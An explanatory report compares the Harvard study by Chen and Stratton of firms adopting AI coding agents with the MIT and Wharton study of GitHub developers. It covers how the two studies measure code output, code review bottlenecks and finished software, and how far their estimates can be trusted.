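# The Harvard study of AI coding agents compared with earlier evidence on developer productivity

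## What the studies count, from a line of code to shipped software

AI coding tools use large language models to write and edit code, either alongside a human developer or alone. Developers who use them produce much more code, but the amount of software that firms finish has risen by far less, or by too little to measure. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, found that firms adopting AI coding agents wrote about 30% more lines of code but had no statistically significant rise in completed work, meaning that chance could easily explain any increase. Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, reports that a November revision puts the increases at 44% for lines of code and 13.7% for completed work, the second of which is borderline significant.

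Knowing the steps between a line of code and a piece of finished work helps explain such a gap. These steps are much the same at most software firms, and one small feature can illustrate them.

### One feature, from request to release

A product manager who wants a "reset password" button on the company's website might request it by opening an issue in Jira, Atlassian's planning tool. An issue is one tracked piece of work, with a description, a status and usually the name of the person who will do it. (Atlassian now says "work item", but researchers have kept the older word.) Atlassian's *Jira work items overview* lists the standard types. A story describes a need from the user's point of view, a bug is a fault that needs fixing, a task covers most other work, and sub-tasks divide any of these into smaller steps. An epic is a larger body of work, such as "account recovery", made up of many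 issues. Teams can also create their own types, and some use Jira for helpdesk tickets or leave requests. The reset button may be one story at one firm and six tasks at another, so a count of issues means little unless researchers compare each firm with its own past.

A developer picks up the issue and writes the code: the button, a page that asks for an email address, a routine that creates a one-time link, the email with the link, and some automated tests. Suppose this comes to 200 lines in six files. Both numbers are easy to collect, because version-control software (usually Git) logs every change, but they are also easy to inflate. A clumsy solution of 400 lines scores twice as high as a neat one of 200, and a developer who improves the program by deleting code scores nothing on a count of lines added.

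From time to time the developer saves the work as a commit, a bundle of related changes that has a short description and can be reversed later. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, use weekly commits as their main measure of task-level productivity. But one developer may make a single commit for the whole button while another makes ten, and some AI agents commit automatically, which makes the counts even harder to compare. Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026), a tally of agent activity on the code-hosting site GitHub, has to count Replit Agent by the checkpoint commits it makes at every prompt and OpenAI's Codex by a different unit.

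The developer does all this on a branch, a parallel copy of the code that can be changed without affecting the main version. To add the button to the main version, the developer opens a pull request, which GitHub's *About pull requests* defines as a proposal to merge changes from one branch into another. Automated checks run the tests. A colleague then usually does a code review, which involves reading the changes and commenting on particular lines. The colleague may ask for corrections, for example if the reset link never expires. Once the reviewer approves, someone merges the pull request into the main branch.

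A count of opened pull requests includes those that reviewers reject or nobody reads, while a count of merged ones excludes them. Neither count shows how much time colleagues spent on review. Chen and Stratton therefore separately measure how long review lasts, what share of pull requests need revision, and how many comments reviewers leave. Demirer and colleagues collect activity only from the main branches of public repositories (a repository stores one project's code and its history). Their data omit work on abandoned side branches and code that companies keep private, which normally includes the code for commercial websites.

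Customers can't use merged code until it is deployed and released. Deployment puts the code on the company's servers, and release makes the feature available to users. Thoughtworks' *Decoupling deployment from release* (2016) recommends keeping the two terms strictly separate. The team might deploy the reset button on Monday behind a feature flag, a switch in the code that keeps it hidden, and turn it on for customers on Thursday. Shore and Warden (2021) point out in *Feature Flags* that many teams deploy and release in a single step, since everything they deploy goes live immediately.

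On GitHub, the word "release" has a narrower meaning. GitHub's *About releases* describes a packaged version of the software, with notes and download links, tied to a tag that marks one point in the project's history. Demirer and colleagues count these releases. The count suits programs that people download and install, but not a company website, because a web team can update its servers 20 times a day without ever publishing a package. Most developers publish no releases in a given week, so an estimate for releases is based on far fewer people than an estimate for commits.

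When the button works in production, on the live system, someone marks the Jira issue as resolved. Chen and Stratton count resolved issues as finished work, reasoning that issues are resolved once the code has reached production. A resolved epic stands for an entire project or feature. These counts have the advantage of measuring work the firm asked for, however much code it took. But they depend on people keeping Jira up to date, and they count a five-minute wording change the same as the reset button. Also, if AI led teams to write bigger issues, the total could stay flat while the firm delivered more. Chen and Stratton check for this with a machine-learning model that predicts how long an engineer would need to resolve each issue.

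### Output, delivery and value

Lines, commits and pull requests are output measures, because they count code. Resolved issues, deployments and releases are delivery measures, which count finished work on its way into use or time how fast it gets there. Much of the vocabulary for delivery comes from DORA, a Google research programme on how software teams perform. DORA measures throughput by change lead time (from a commit to its successful deployment), deployment frequency, and the time a team needs to recover from a failed deployment. It measures instability by the change fail rate (the share of deployments that need immediate repair) and the deployment rework rate (the share that are unplanned and made because of an incident in production). If the reset button locks customers out and the team has to withdraw it, the deployment still adds to deployment frequency, and the failure shows up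 only in the measures of instability and recovery.

Economists use the term pass-through for the share of a gain at one stage that carries over to a later stage. If a firm wrote 40% more code and resolved 10% more issues, the pass-through from code to issues would be a quarter. Low pass-through may mean that work piles up along the way, for example in review, or it may result from how output is counted. If an AI tool writes 300 lines where a person would have written 200, code output rises by half with no extra work to deliver, so pass-through looks low even though nothing was delayed. Comparing commits with resolved issues is therefore usually more informative than comparing lines with resolved issues, though commits have the weaknesses already described.

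The number of resolved issues doesn't measure value to users. Jira shows one resolved issue whether customers never find the reset button or it spares the support desk hundreds of calls a week. Demirer and colleagues come closest to measuring value by tracking use, through the number of ratings or downloads for new applications in the Apple App Store, the Google Play Store, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge. Those figures leave out software that firms build for their own staff or sell to other businesses, and they are only an indirect guide to quality.

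### Three generations of tool

The studies also test different tools, and a result for one is weak evidence about another. Autocomplete came first. GitHub launched Copilot in June 2022 as a program that uses the code around the cursor to suggest what might come next, and the developer accepts, edits or ignores the suggestion. Developers began using chatbots after ChatGPT appeared that November, typically copying suggested code into their projects by hand. In September 2023, Copilot and the code editor Cursor both added a chat window with direct access to the project. Autocomplete and chat are both coding assistants, meaning that they suggest code and the developer decides what to do with it.

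Interactive agents spread from early 2025. The developer describes a job, and the agent finds the relevant files, edits several of them, runs the tests and revises its work while the developer watches and approves. Demirer and colleagues call such tools "sync agents", because the developer and the agent work at the same time. Copilot's agent mode, Cursor and Anthropic's Claude Code all work this way. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, found that people typically make most of the decisions about what to do, while the model makes most of the decisions about how to do it.

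An autonomous agent (their "async agent") can work while the developer does something else. GitHub introduced one on 19 May 2025. The developer assigns it a GitHub issue, as they would a colleague, and the agent starts a virtual machine in the cloud, writes the code, runs the tests and prepares a draft pull request for the developer to review. OpenAI's Codex, first released in April 2025, can work in the same way. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's analysis of its own usage data, reports that the number of active Codex users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, fastest among people outside its original audience of software developers.

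The two kinds of agent overlap. Codex and Claude Code can work as either, depending on how large a job the developer hands over and how closely they supervise it. The jobs are also getting larger. Johnston and colleagues estimate that the share of individual users who gave Codex at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first months of 2026. The adopters whom Demirer and colleagues follow had all started by December 2025, so even a study of agents may describe a way of working that many developers no longer use.

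The counts also depend on the type of tool. Autocomplete helps developers type lines of code faster but leaves every later step to them. An autonomous agent makes commits and pull requests itself, so those counts can rise while the developer is doing something else.

### How a study turns counts into an effect

Many company figures come from telemetry, the usage and activity records that software tools collect automatically. If telemetry shows that a developer made more commits after starting to use AI, the cause could still be something else, such as a new project started the same week. To attribute the increase to the tool, researchers need to estimate what would have happened without it.

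A randomised trial makes that estimate by assigning the AI tool at random, either to some developers or to some of each developer's tasks. Suppose 200 developers each build the reset button, and half of them, chosen at random, get the tool. With that many people, the two halves will be much alike in skill and enthusiasm, so a difference in average hours comes from either the tool or chance, and statisticians can calculate how large a difference chance would plausibly produce. No other design deals so well with the tendency of keen developers to adopt AI first. But trials are expensive to run, and many cover only a single task or a few weeks. Timing individual developers also misses what happens when a whole team's extra pull requests go to the same few reviewers.

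Because firms choose whether to buy software, researchers studying whole firms mostly use difference-in-differences. If firms that adopt agents in March go from 100 resolved issues a month to 125, while firms that have not yet adopted go from 100 to 110 over the same period, the estimated effect is the difference between the two increases, or 15 issues a month. Chen and Stratton use a staggered version, in which firms adopt at different dates and late adopters serve as the comparison for early ones until they adopt too. The method assumes that both groups would have followed parallel trends without the tool. Chen and Stratton defend this assumption by arguing that security checks, legal approval and pilots take some firms much longer than others, plausibly for reasons unrelated to how fast the firm is growing. A firm that buys agents because it is about to launch a big product would violate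 the assumption. The estimate also measures the effect of adoption by the firm, so where many employees barely use the tool, it will be lower than the effect on a person who uses it every day.

A matched event study usually compares individuals. Researchers pair each adopter with a similar person who did not adopt, line up the pairs by adoption date, and follow the gap between them week by week. Demirer and colleagues look for a partner who opened a pull request on the day the adopter took up the tool and who had been about as active over the previous 12 weeks. Unusually, they take the partner's record from one year earlier, because many apparent non-adopters in 2025 may have been using AI without leaving any public trace. The main risk is that people often pick up a new tool just as they begin a busy stretch, which researchers can then mistake for the tool's effect. As a check, Demirer and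 colleagues run the same comparison on two non-AI coding tools.

They also take the mean of each person's percentage change, which can differ widely from the change in total work. A developer who goes from one commit a week to two has gained 100%, and one who goes from 50 to 55 has gained 10%. The mean of those is 55%, though the pair together make only about 12% more commits. Both figures are correct, but a reader who wants to know how much more software exists needs the second, because it measures the total amount of work rather than the typical person's change.

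In a self-report survey, developers estimate how much time AI saves them or how much more they get done, and no one counts their output. Surveys are cheap and can include developers whose code outsiders can't see. But a developer who has built the reset button only once, with AI, can only guess how long it would have taken without it. Developers who like the tool may also be more likely to respond and may give higher estimates.

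## The Harvard study by Chen and Stratton

Fiona Chen and James Stratton have revised their paper more than once since the first version of 7 January 2026, and the results have changed. It is Chen's job market paper, the work a doctoral candidate in economics presents when applying for academic posts. Jellyfish, the company that supplied the data, announced a preliminary version covering 100,000 engineers at 500 companies. The press coverage of October 2026 used the version of 4 August, which covers 718 firms, with data up to March 2026. A version of 14 November adds data up to August 2026, and Woodruff has summarised its results.

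The table compares the August and November figures for coding agents. The August figures for review time and comments come from Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an AI-written article about the paper.

| | Version of 4 August | Version of 14 November |
|---|---|---|
| Firms | 718 | 655 |
| Workers | about 700,000 | 720,542 |
| Work events | about 300 million | 445 million |
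| Period | January 2021 to March 2026 | January 2021 to August 2026 |
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +35.7% |
| Resolved Jira issues | small rise, not significant; more than 12% ruled out | +13.7%, borderline significant |
| Review time per pull request | +49% | +56.1% |
| Comments per pull request | +35% | +38.6% |

The revision matters most for finished work. In August, Chen and Stratton found an increase in resolved issues that chance could easily explain, and they ruled out one larger than 12%. Their November estimate is 13.7%. The two results don't necessarily contradict each other, because the versions cover different periods and different sets of firms. The November version adds five months, which bring in newer agents and give firms more time to learn how to use them. It also has 63 fewer firms but more workers, so the longer period can't be the only change.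 Whatever the reason for the higher estimate, 12% can no longer be treated as the upper limit on how much agents can increase a firm's output.

The two versions may still reflect the same pattern. In November, resolved issues rose 13.7%, about 31% as much as lines of code, which rose 44%. At the same ratio, the 30% rise in lines that Chen and Stratton found in August would have meant about 9% more resolved issues, which they couldn't rule out. The effect on code may simply have grown, with resolved issues rising roughly in proportion until the increase was large enough to detect.

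The November estimate is still imprecise. "Borderline" means that the confidence interval, or range of plausible values, starts at about zero. Such intervals usually extend about equally far on each side of the estimate, so this one would reach roughly 27%. Agents probably raise the amount of finished work, but the true increase could be anywhere from a few per cent to a quarter.

The October headlines made stronger claims than even the August results justified. WinFuture's *Programmier-KI produziert zwar mehr Code, aber nicht mehr Software* (2026) means that programming AI produces more code but not more software. Some summaries said that firms put out no more releases than before, but Chen and Stratton counted resolved Jira issues and epics, not releases. They found too little evidence of a rise in these counts, which doesn't show that there was none.

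### The data and the comparison

Jellyfish sells software that shows managers what their engineering teams are doing. Chen and Stratton use five kinds of records from its customers: staff information, coding activity from systems such as GitHub, task progress from systems such as Jira, meetings from calendars such as Google's, and use of three AI tools (GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code). For a feature like the reset button, these records would show when someone opened the issue, who wrote the code, how long the pull request waited, how many comments reviewers left, and when the team marked the issue resolved.

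AI Engineer, which runs conferences for people who build with AI, has a summary of a 2025 talk on this approach by Nicholas Arcolano, then Jellyfish's head of research. Usage records alone show only whether developers use AI. By linking them to GitHub and Jira, Jellyfish can also see what happens to the work. This is the study's main advantage over research on public repositories, since most companies keep their code and Jira boards private.

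Chen and Stratton estimate the effects of assistants and agents separately, each time comparing early adopters with later ones. The records begin in January 2021, long before firms had agents, so researchers can check whether early and late adopters were already following different trends. Similar trends in those years would make the assumption of parallel trends more plausible but would not prove it. Changes that coincide with the adoption of agents are a harder problem. For example, a new head of engineering might buy agents, reorganise the teams and tighten the rules for using Jira in the same quarter. The estimated effect of agents would then include the effects of the other two changes.

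Chen and Stratton measure the output of whole firms, including engineers who don't use agents, so their estimates are smaller than the effect on those who do. Suppose a firm has 100 engineers who all write the same amount of code. If 40 of them start using agents and each writes 75% more, while the other 60 carry on as before, the firm's output of code rises by 30%. Chen and Stratton say this probably explains why their estimates for code are at the low end of recent research. But partial use should dilute the effect on resolved issues about as much, so it can't explain why code rose so much more than finished work did. Measuring everything a firm finishes also has the advantage of accounting for the time that colleagues lose to reviewing extra pull requests.

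Chen and Stratton's August version lists usage data for only Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code, although Arcolano's talk also covered autonomous agents such as Devin and OpenAI's Codex. A firm whose engineers used only Codex, or used agents through personal accounts, might therefore appear to have no agents. If such firms serve as comparisons, the estimates will be too low because the comparison group also includes some of the effect of agents. As with partial use, this should reduce the figures for both code and finished work.

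### More code, and how much more finished work

In the August version, firms that adopted coding assistants wrote 12% more lines of code, made 9% more commits and opened 5% more pull requests. Only the rise in commits was statistically significant. The rise in lines of code was larger but not significant, probably because line counts vary much more from month to month. A single imported library can add thousands of lines.

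Agents had much bigger effects, increasing lines of code by 30%, commits by 20% and pull requests by 23%, all significant. Pipeline Mag cites an estimate from the newsletter AI Weekly that the extra code came to about 1,500 lines per worker per month. That would mean workers added an average of about 5,000 lines a month before their firms adopted agents.

Chen and Stratton then look at whether firms finished more work. The numbers of resolved issues and epics rose slightly after firms adopted either assistants or agents, but none of these increases was statistically significant in the August version. In the November version, assistants again had almost no effect on resolved issues.

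A statistically insignificant result doesn't show that the effect is zero. Suppose, for illustration, that the August estimate was a 3% rise, with a margin of error of nine percentage points either way. The true effect could then be anything from a 6% fall to a 12% rise. For a firm with 200 engineers, 12% more finished work would be like hiring another 24, which could easily justify the cost of the tools. And because the figure is an average over the whole firm, the gain among users could be larger. If only 40% of engineers used agents and the rest were unaffected, a 12% rise for the firm would mean a 30% rise for the users.

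The August estimates do rule out the possibility that finished work grew as fast as code. Even the highest plausible figure for finished work, 12%, is well below the central estimates for commits (20%), pull requests (23%) and lines of code (30%). The gap remains in the November figures, where resolved issues rose by 13.7% and pull requests by 35.7%, so resolved issues grew a little under 40% as much as pull requests.

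Chen and Stratton checked whether issues got bigger after adoption and found no evidence of a change in the average time their model predicted an engineer would need. This makes it unlikely that firms were resolving much larger issues. But the prediction can reflect only what is in the issue's record. If an agent helps a developer build a more polished reset button under the same one-line description, the predicted time stays the same, so the improvement isn't counted.

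Firms might also have finished the same number of issues but done them worse. According to Woodruff, the November version checks for this and reports no significant change in the number of bug reports per developer after adoption, with an estimate slightly below zero. Woodruff adds that bug reports in Jira are very different from a count of production outages, on which the paper has no data. The number of bug reports doesn't measure severity, since an hour-long website outage and a misaligned logo may each produce one report.

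Chen and Stratton found no sign that firms were replacing engineers. They measured total employment by the number of people who list the firm as their employer on LinkedIn, and engineering employment by the number of active workers in Jellyfish's records. The August estimate of agents' effect on total employment was close to zero and rules out a fall of more than 2.9%. The estimate for engineers was also close to zero but much less precise, ruling out only a fall of more than 13.8%.

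That is a wide margin for the group most exposed to the tools, since a firm could have cut one engineer in ten without contradicting the estimate. The margin also affects how to read the results on finished work, because a firm that resolves as many issues as before with 10% fewer engineers is resolving about 11% more per engineer. Nothing in the August results suggests that this was common, but they are not precise enough to rule it out.

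### What happens in code review

Chen and Stratton attribute the gap between code and finished work to code review. In the August version, the average time a pull request spent in review rose by 49% after firms adopted agents, and comments per pull request rose by 35%. The share of pull requests on which reviewers asked for changes rose by 12 percentage points, from 13% before adoption to about a quarter.

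A rough calculation shows how this could offset most of the increase in code. Before agents, a firm that opened 100 pull requests a month would have had 13 sent back for changes and 87 passed unchanged. With agents, it would open 123 and have about 31 sent back, leaving 92 that pass unchanged. The firm would therefore open 23% more pull requests, but only 6% more would pass at the first attempt. Most of the 31 may eventually be merged, but only after somebody corrects them and somebody else reviews them again. The calculation combines averages that Chen and Stratton estimated separately, so it gives only an idea of the scale.

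The number of open pull requests grows faster than the number submitted, because it depends on both how many arrive and how long each one stays open. In the November version, 35.7% more arrive and each takes 56.1% longer to be approved. On those figures, a team that usually had 20 pull requests open would have about 42.

Reviewers could be slower because they have more pull requests to read or because each one needs more work. Pipeline Mag argues for the second explanation because the average size of a pull request didn't change significantly, while the share that needed changes nearly doubled. This suggests that the code was probably worse when it reached reviewers. Chen and Stratton's model of software production allows for this, since it includes AI's effect on code quality as well as on the speed of writing code.

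The November figures suggest that both explanations are partly right. Woodruff reports that pull requests waited 59.9% longer for review to start, and that the review then took 58.5% longer. The longer wait is consistent with more pull requests going to the same people. The reviews may have taken longer because the code needed more correction, but also because reviewers with full queues kept breaking off for other work. A firm with too many pull requests can train more reviewers, but if agents are producing poor drafts, the developers who run them need to check the code before asking a colleague to read it.

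When Jellyfish announced the preliminary version, it wrote that code quality did not seem to be suffering. By August, Chen and Stratton had found that reviewers were sending back nearly twice as large a share of pull requests. The November result on bug reports is compatible with both findings. Drafts may have got worse while the software that customers received stayed about as good, because reviewers caught the problems. Woodruff had expected overloaded reviewers to start approving code with barely a glance, and concedes that at these firms they did not.

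Firms moved workers towards review. In the August version of the study, the share of workers who reviewed code rose by 14%. In November, Chen and Stratton estimated that the labour spent on coding fell by 22.7% and the labour spent on review rose by 43.4%. Combined with the 44% rise in lines, this would mean that an hour of coding produced about 86% more lines, so the gain at the coding stage may be larger than the headline figure for code. It also means that part of the time agents saved went into checking the code they wrote.

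Moving more people into review has limits. In the November data, people who already knew the code did 82.8% of reviews. Someone who has never seen the account-handling code can spot a typo in the reset button but may not realise that another team's login page depends on the same link. As Woodruff points out, a firm's review capacity therefore depends on how many of its people understand each part of the system, and hiring doesn't quickly change that.

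AI tools did only a small part of the code review. Nearly 80% of the firms had used an AI review tool by March 2026, according to Pipeline Mag, but the tools took part in 10.8% of pull requests and wrote 23.3% of review comments. If both shares cover the same set of pull requests, AI tools left about twice as many comments on each pull request they reviewed as the average pull request received from all reviewers.

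The rise in comments may therefore not show that people were working harder. The count may include comments by AI tools, which firms may have hardly used before they adopted agents. In that case, a pull request that once drew 10 comments would now draw 13.5, but AI would have written about three of them, so the human total would be almost unchanged. The increases in review time and in requests for changes are harder to explain this way, so they are better evidence of a bottleneck.

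Chen and Stratton also interviewed people who build software, 21 of them by Woodruff's count. One junior engineer told them that colleagues could produce commits very quickly but "code review was still the bottleneck". Only one senior engineer on the project had permission to approve changes, and that person could review the junior engineer's work about once a week. Features finished quickly with an agent could therefore still wait days to reach production.

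The same interview suggests another explanation for the slower reviews. After outages that followed AI-generated commits, the company began requiring a senior engineer to approve any AI-generated code. This rule lengthens the wait even for good code, and a senior engineer who has just dealt with an outage may ask for more changes than a colleague would have a year earlier. Some of the rise in rejected drafts could therefore come from stricter standards rather than changes in the code.

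The study can't separate delay caused by the code from delay caused by the new rules. If a firm wants to know what happened to others after they adopted agents, the rules count as part of the effect, because firms introduced them in response to agents. But a firm that wants to predict its own experience needs to know which of the two caused the delay, since it can choose its own rules. One interview shows that such rules exist, but 21 interviews are too few to show how common they are.

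*Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?* (Awan, 2026) followed 669 developers in 103 open-source GitHub repositories before and after agents began contributing. Reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive, the opposite of what Chen and Stratton found. But the same shift appeared among 228 developers in repositories without agents, so Awan attributes it to a wider change in how people develop software. The largest effect Awan links to agents is that pull request descriptions became 76.8% longer.

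The difference may lie in who bears the consequences of a mistake. A company loses money the day its website fails, and it can order senior staff to check every change. Volunteers who maintain a free project cannot give one another such orders and often have little time. If that is the reason, the review bottleneck is a feature of companies with strict approval procedures and will not necessarily appear wherever people use agents.

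### How far the results can be trusted

All the firms in the study are customers of one analytics company. A business that pays for software to monitor its engineering teams probably has managers who care about process, and Woodruff presumes that such firms are more disciplined than most. They are also more likely to require code review. The study therefore offers little guidance on firms like a start-up with three developers who merge their own code. Such a firm has no review queue, so agents might raise its output by more, or let more faults through to its customers.

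The Jira data are also a weak point, even with the check on the size of issues. Agents make small jobs so easy that a developer may fix a slow page or write a tool for the support desk without opening an issue, which leaves useful work out of the count of resolved issues. A busy team may also leave finished issues open for weeks, though this affects the estimate only if adopting agents changes that habit.

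Planning also limits output. Product managers decide what goes into Jira, and many teams plan a fixed amount of work for each fortnight. If developers finish early but managers keep planning the same number of issues, the number of resolved issues will stay flat. The longer review times show that review slowed down, but it may not have been the only constraint. A firm that doubled its reviewing capacity might run out of well-planned work.

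The study may also cover too short a period to capture the full effect of agents. Interactive agents spread only from early 2025, so even the earliest adopters had used them for little more than a year by March 2026, when the August version's data end. An epic can take several months, and many that teams began after adopting agents would still have been open. Developers also need time to learn which jobs to give an agent, and reviewers to learn which mistakes to look for. The estimate for resolved issues was larger in November, which is consistent with a delayed effect, but equally with better agents or a different set of firms. Neither version covers agents released after August 2026.

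Chen and Stratton depend on Jellyfish for their data. Under the research agreement, the company checked the manuscript for proprietary information, but they state that it did not review the scientific content. Their funding came from three sources that do not sell coding agents: the Stripe Economics of AI Fellowship, a Harvard Kennedy School programme on wealth distribution and social policy, and the AI at Work programme of Schmidt Sciences.

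Jellyfish has a commercial interest in the subject, because a manager who hears that more code doesn't mean more finished work has a reason to buy software that measures both. It publicised the preliminary version and asked in the headline where the business impact was. *Does AI Assistance Mean Engineers Are Doing Less Coding Work?*, by Chen and Stratton, also presented some of their continuing research on the company's blog. None of this is evidence that Jellyfish influenced the findings. A more practical concern is that the data are proprietary, so other economists can't simply download them and test whether the results hold for different firms or a different definition of adoption. The estimate went from insignificant to borderline between two versions, so such choices could well determine whether it is statistically significant.

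Published criticism has been sparse. Pipeline Mag reported on 14 October that it had found no direct criticism of the paper. It mainly objected that the data are observational and that stricter approval rules might explain part of the result. In November, Woodruff expressed reservations about the type of firm studied and the lack of data on outages, but otherwise accepted the findings and withdrew an earlier claim that most teams approve AI-written code with little scrutiny. For now, the strongest outside check comes from researchers who used different data, above all Demirer and colleagues, who also found that gains in coding translate into smaller gains in released software.

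## The MIT and Wharton study of GitHub developers

Demirer and colleagues published their paper on 27 May 2026, about two months before the version of the Harvard study that made the news. Mert Demirer and Liyuan Yang worked at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and Leon Musolff at Wharton, the University of Pennsylvania's business school. They studied individual developers on GitHub rather than firms. Overall, they reported increases of 180% in commits, 50% in the number of projects a developer works on in a week, and 30% in releases. Each of these totals adds up separate estimates for different tools and, in part, different people, so the separate estimates are more informative than the totals.

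### Finding out who had started using AI

The researchers downloaded developers' public commits and pull requests up to March 2026 and linked them to confidential records from Microsoft, which owns GitHub and sells Copilot. To estimate a tool's effect, they needed to know when each developer started using it, and they had to determine that date differently for each tool.

To study autocomplete, the researchers looked at people who subscribed to Copilot in 2022, when autocomplete was its only feature. Microsoft's records also show who used Copilot's interactive agent and when. Anthropic shares no such records, so for Claude Code the researchers searched public repositories for a file called CLAUDE.md, which holds instructions that the tool reads at the start of a session. They treated a developer's first commit to such a file as the date of adoption. Autonomous agents are easier to identify,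 because GitHub's agent opens pull requests from its own account and Codex works on branches whose names begin with "codex/".

The estimates for commits cover about 14,000 adopters of autocomplete and 121,000 adoptions of agents, where a person who adopted two agents counts twice. Most of these people did little work in public. The median adopter had been making between 1.8 and 3 commits a week, depending on the agent. Many are probably hobbyists, or professionals whose main work is in private repositories.

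### Why the comparison group comes from a year earlier

Demirer and colleagues pair someone who started using Claude Code on 10 June 2025 with a similarly active developer from 10 June 2024. They measure how much each developer changes from their own earlier average, and treat the difference between the two changes as the effect of the tool.

The researchers went back a year partly because of hidden AI use among apparent non-adopters. They also worried that developers who had not tried an agent by 2025 might be unusual, for instance because they were losing interest in GitHub. Comparing adopters with people whose activity was fading would make any tool look good. Using the same week of the year also evens out the effects of holidays and university terms.

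The estimate could be biased if other changes made activity grow at different rates in 2024 and 2025. A constant difference between the two years would not bias it, because the method compares each person with their own past. But if chatbots improved faster in late 2025 than in late 2024, and adopters used them alongside their agents, the extra commits would be counted as an effect of the agents. Everyone in the comparison group was also on GitHub before 2020, while some adopters may be newcomers who are still building up their activity. The two groups moved in parallel in the 11 weeks before adoption, which is reassuring, but 11 weeks is a short time to spot a trend.

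The researchers matched people only on commits, so the pairs differ in other ways. Before adoption, for example, the median Claude Code adopter changed 1,618 lines a week and the median partner changed 468.

MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, a 2 September 2026 article from Demirer's own business school, describes the comparison group as developers who didn't use AI. That isn't quite right for the agents, because developers in 2024 could already use autocomplete and chatbots, and many probably did. The estimates are therefore closer to the gain from adding an agent to older tools.

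### From lines of code to releases

The table gives the average change 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. Earlier weeks are a poor guide because people experiment with a new tool. In the first week after adopting an agent, they made 259% more commits than usual. The last column is for Docker, a non-AI tool that the researchers used as a check.

| Weekly measure | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | Sum of the three | Docker |
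|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines changed | +228.2% | +741.3% | +658.3% | +1,627.8% | +182.6% |
| Files changed | +50.8% | +187.0% | +52.4% | +290.2% | +67.8% |
| Commits | +35.9% | +109.1% | +33.6% | +178.6% | +23.3% |
| Pull requests | +11.0% | +65.5% | +71.8% | +148.3% | +22.1% |
| Projects worked on | +13.6% | +25.5% | +13.8% | +52.9% | +3.9% |
| Releases | +10.2% | +20.3% | no estimate | +30.5% | +12.4% |

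With interactive agents, developers changed more than eight times as many lines, made about twice as many commits and opened two thirds more pull requests, but releases rose by only a fifth. The estimated increase in commits from autocomplete is slightly above the roughly 26% that earlier field experiments found for the same kind of tool, which is some evidence that the study's method works.

The gains shrink at different stages depending on the tool. With autocomplete, pull requests rose by 11% and releases by 10%, so nearly all the shrinkage came before a pull request existed, and slow reviewers can't explain it. With interactive agents, much of the gain also disappeared between the pull request and the release, where reviewers could be the cause. Demirer and colleagues explain the overall pattern with a model of production in which human work at the later stages limits the value of extra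 code.

The pattern has one exception for autonomous agents, which increased pull requests by a larger percentage than commits. These agents submit each task as a pull request, and the developers had previously averaged fewer than one a week, so a few extra amount to a large percentage increase.

The researchers count releases in an unusual way. For each developer and week, they list the projects to which the developer has committed in the last 12 weeks, then count how many published at least one release that week. A project that goes from one release a week to five does not raise the count, while a developer who corrects a typo in a busy project gets credit for its next release. Someone who spreads their work over more projects will tend to score more releases even if no project ships any faster. With interactive agents, the number of projects rose by 25.5% and releases by 20.3%, so the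 rise in projects alone could account for the rise in releases.

The estimate for releases also leaves out most of the sample. A percentage change cannot be calculated from zero, so the researchers had to drop everyone whose projects had published no release in the weeks before adoption, which left about 14,000 of the 121,000 agent adoptions. This excludes people who published their first program with the help of Claude Code, although agents may have made the most difference to them.

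### How the 180% and the 30% are built

Demirer and colleagues add the effects of each type of tool to get their cumulative figures. Autocomplete raised commits by 36%, which they round to 40%. Adding the 109% for interactive agents gives about 140%, and adding the 34% for commits written by autonomous agents gives about 180%. A developer who already had autocomplete should therefore expect the 109% increase from interactive agents rather than the 140%.

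The researchers did not follow any one group of developers through all three steps. The autocomplete adopters of 2022 averaged 18 commits a week, against about 6 for the agent adopters of 2025. Adding the effects is also only one way to combine them. If the agent adopters already had autocomplete, their gain came on top of a higher starting point, and the effects should be multiplied. That would give a combined gain of about 230% for commits and 33% for releases.

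The 30% for releases is the sum of 10.2% for autocomplete and 20.3% for interactive agents. It leaves out autonomous agents because they can't publish releases themselves, and when a developer publishes one, the researchers can't tell how much the agent's code contributed. The 180% for commits includes all three tools, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. For autocomplete and interactive agents alone, the increases are 145% for commits and 30% for releases, which is still a wide gap.

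The missing estimate matters less than it seems, because the figure for interactive agents already includes people who use autonomous ones. Few developers use only an autonomous agent, so the researchers split the work of those who use both kinds, crediting autonomous agents with the work they wrote and interactive agents with everything else. They couldn't split releases this way, so they counted all of them in the interactive estimate of 20.3%. More than half of the developers in that estimate adopted GitHub's autonomous agent, and their releases rose by 38%. Releases rose by 29% among Claude Code adopters, but by only 0.2% among Codex adopters and 1.3% among adopters of Copilot's interactive agent. An average of these groups doesn't clearly show how interactive agents affect releases.

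These totals date from May, and MIT Sloan was still giving 180%, 50% and 30% in September.

### Small contributors gained most

Quartz (2026) reported that the latest tools produced 741% more lines of code while software releases rose 20%. The 741% figure is a mean of individual percentage changes, which people who had written little code could easily push up, so it does not mean that the world has eight times as much new code.

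Demirer and colleagues found that, with interactive agents, the least active quarter of developers made 217% more commits and the most active quarter made 62% more, though the most active quarter had already been making more than three quarters of all commits. As a further check, they sorted developers into tenths and measured the change in each tenth's combined output. The tenth who had made the most commits made 12% more. The tenth who had changed the most lines changed 3% fewer, and the tenth with the most releases had no measurable change in releases.

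So the total amount of code grew by much less than the headline figures. The 12% for the busiest developers is also far closer than the 109% to the 20% rise in commits that Chen and Stratton found for whole firms. Busy contributors to public projects may have less to gain, for example because they work on large, old programs that are harder for agents to handle. They may also have had less spare time to fill with new projects.

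### Better models, or more practice

Claude Code increased commits by 199%, Codex by 94% and Copilot's interactive agent by 43%. These figures can't be used to rank the products, because different people chose each one. Claude Code runs mainly from a command line, and Demirer and colleagues suggest that its adopters may be more skilled programmers who would have got more out of any agent.

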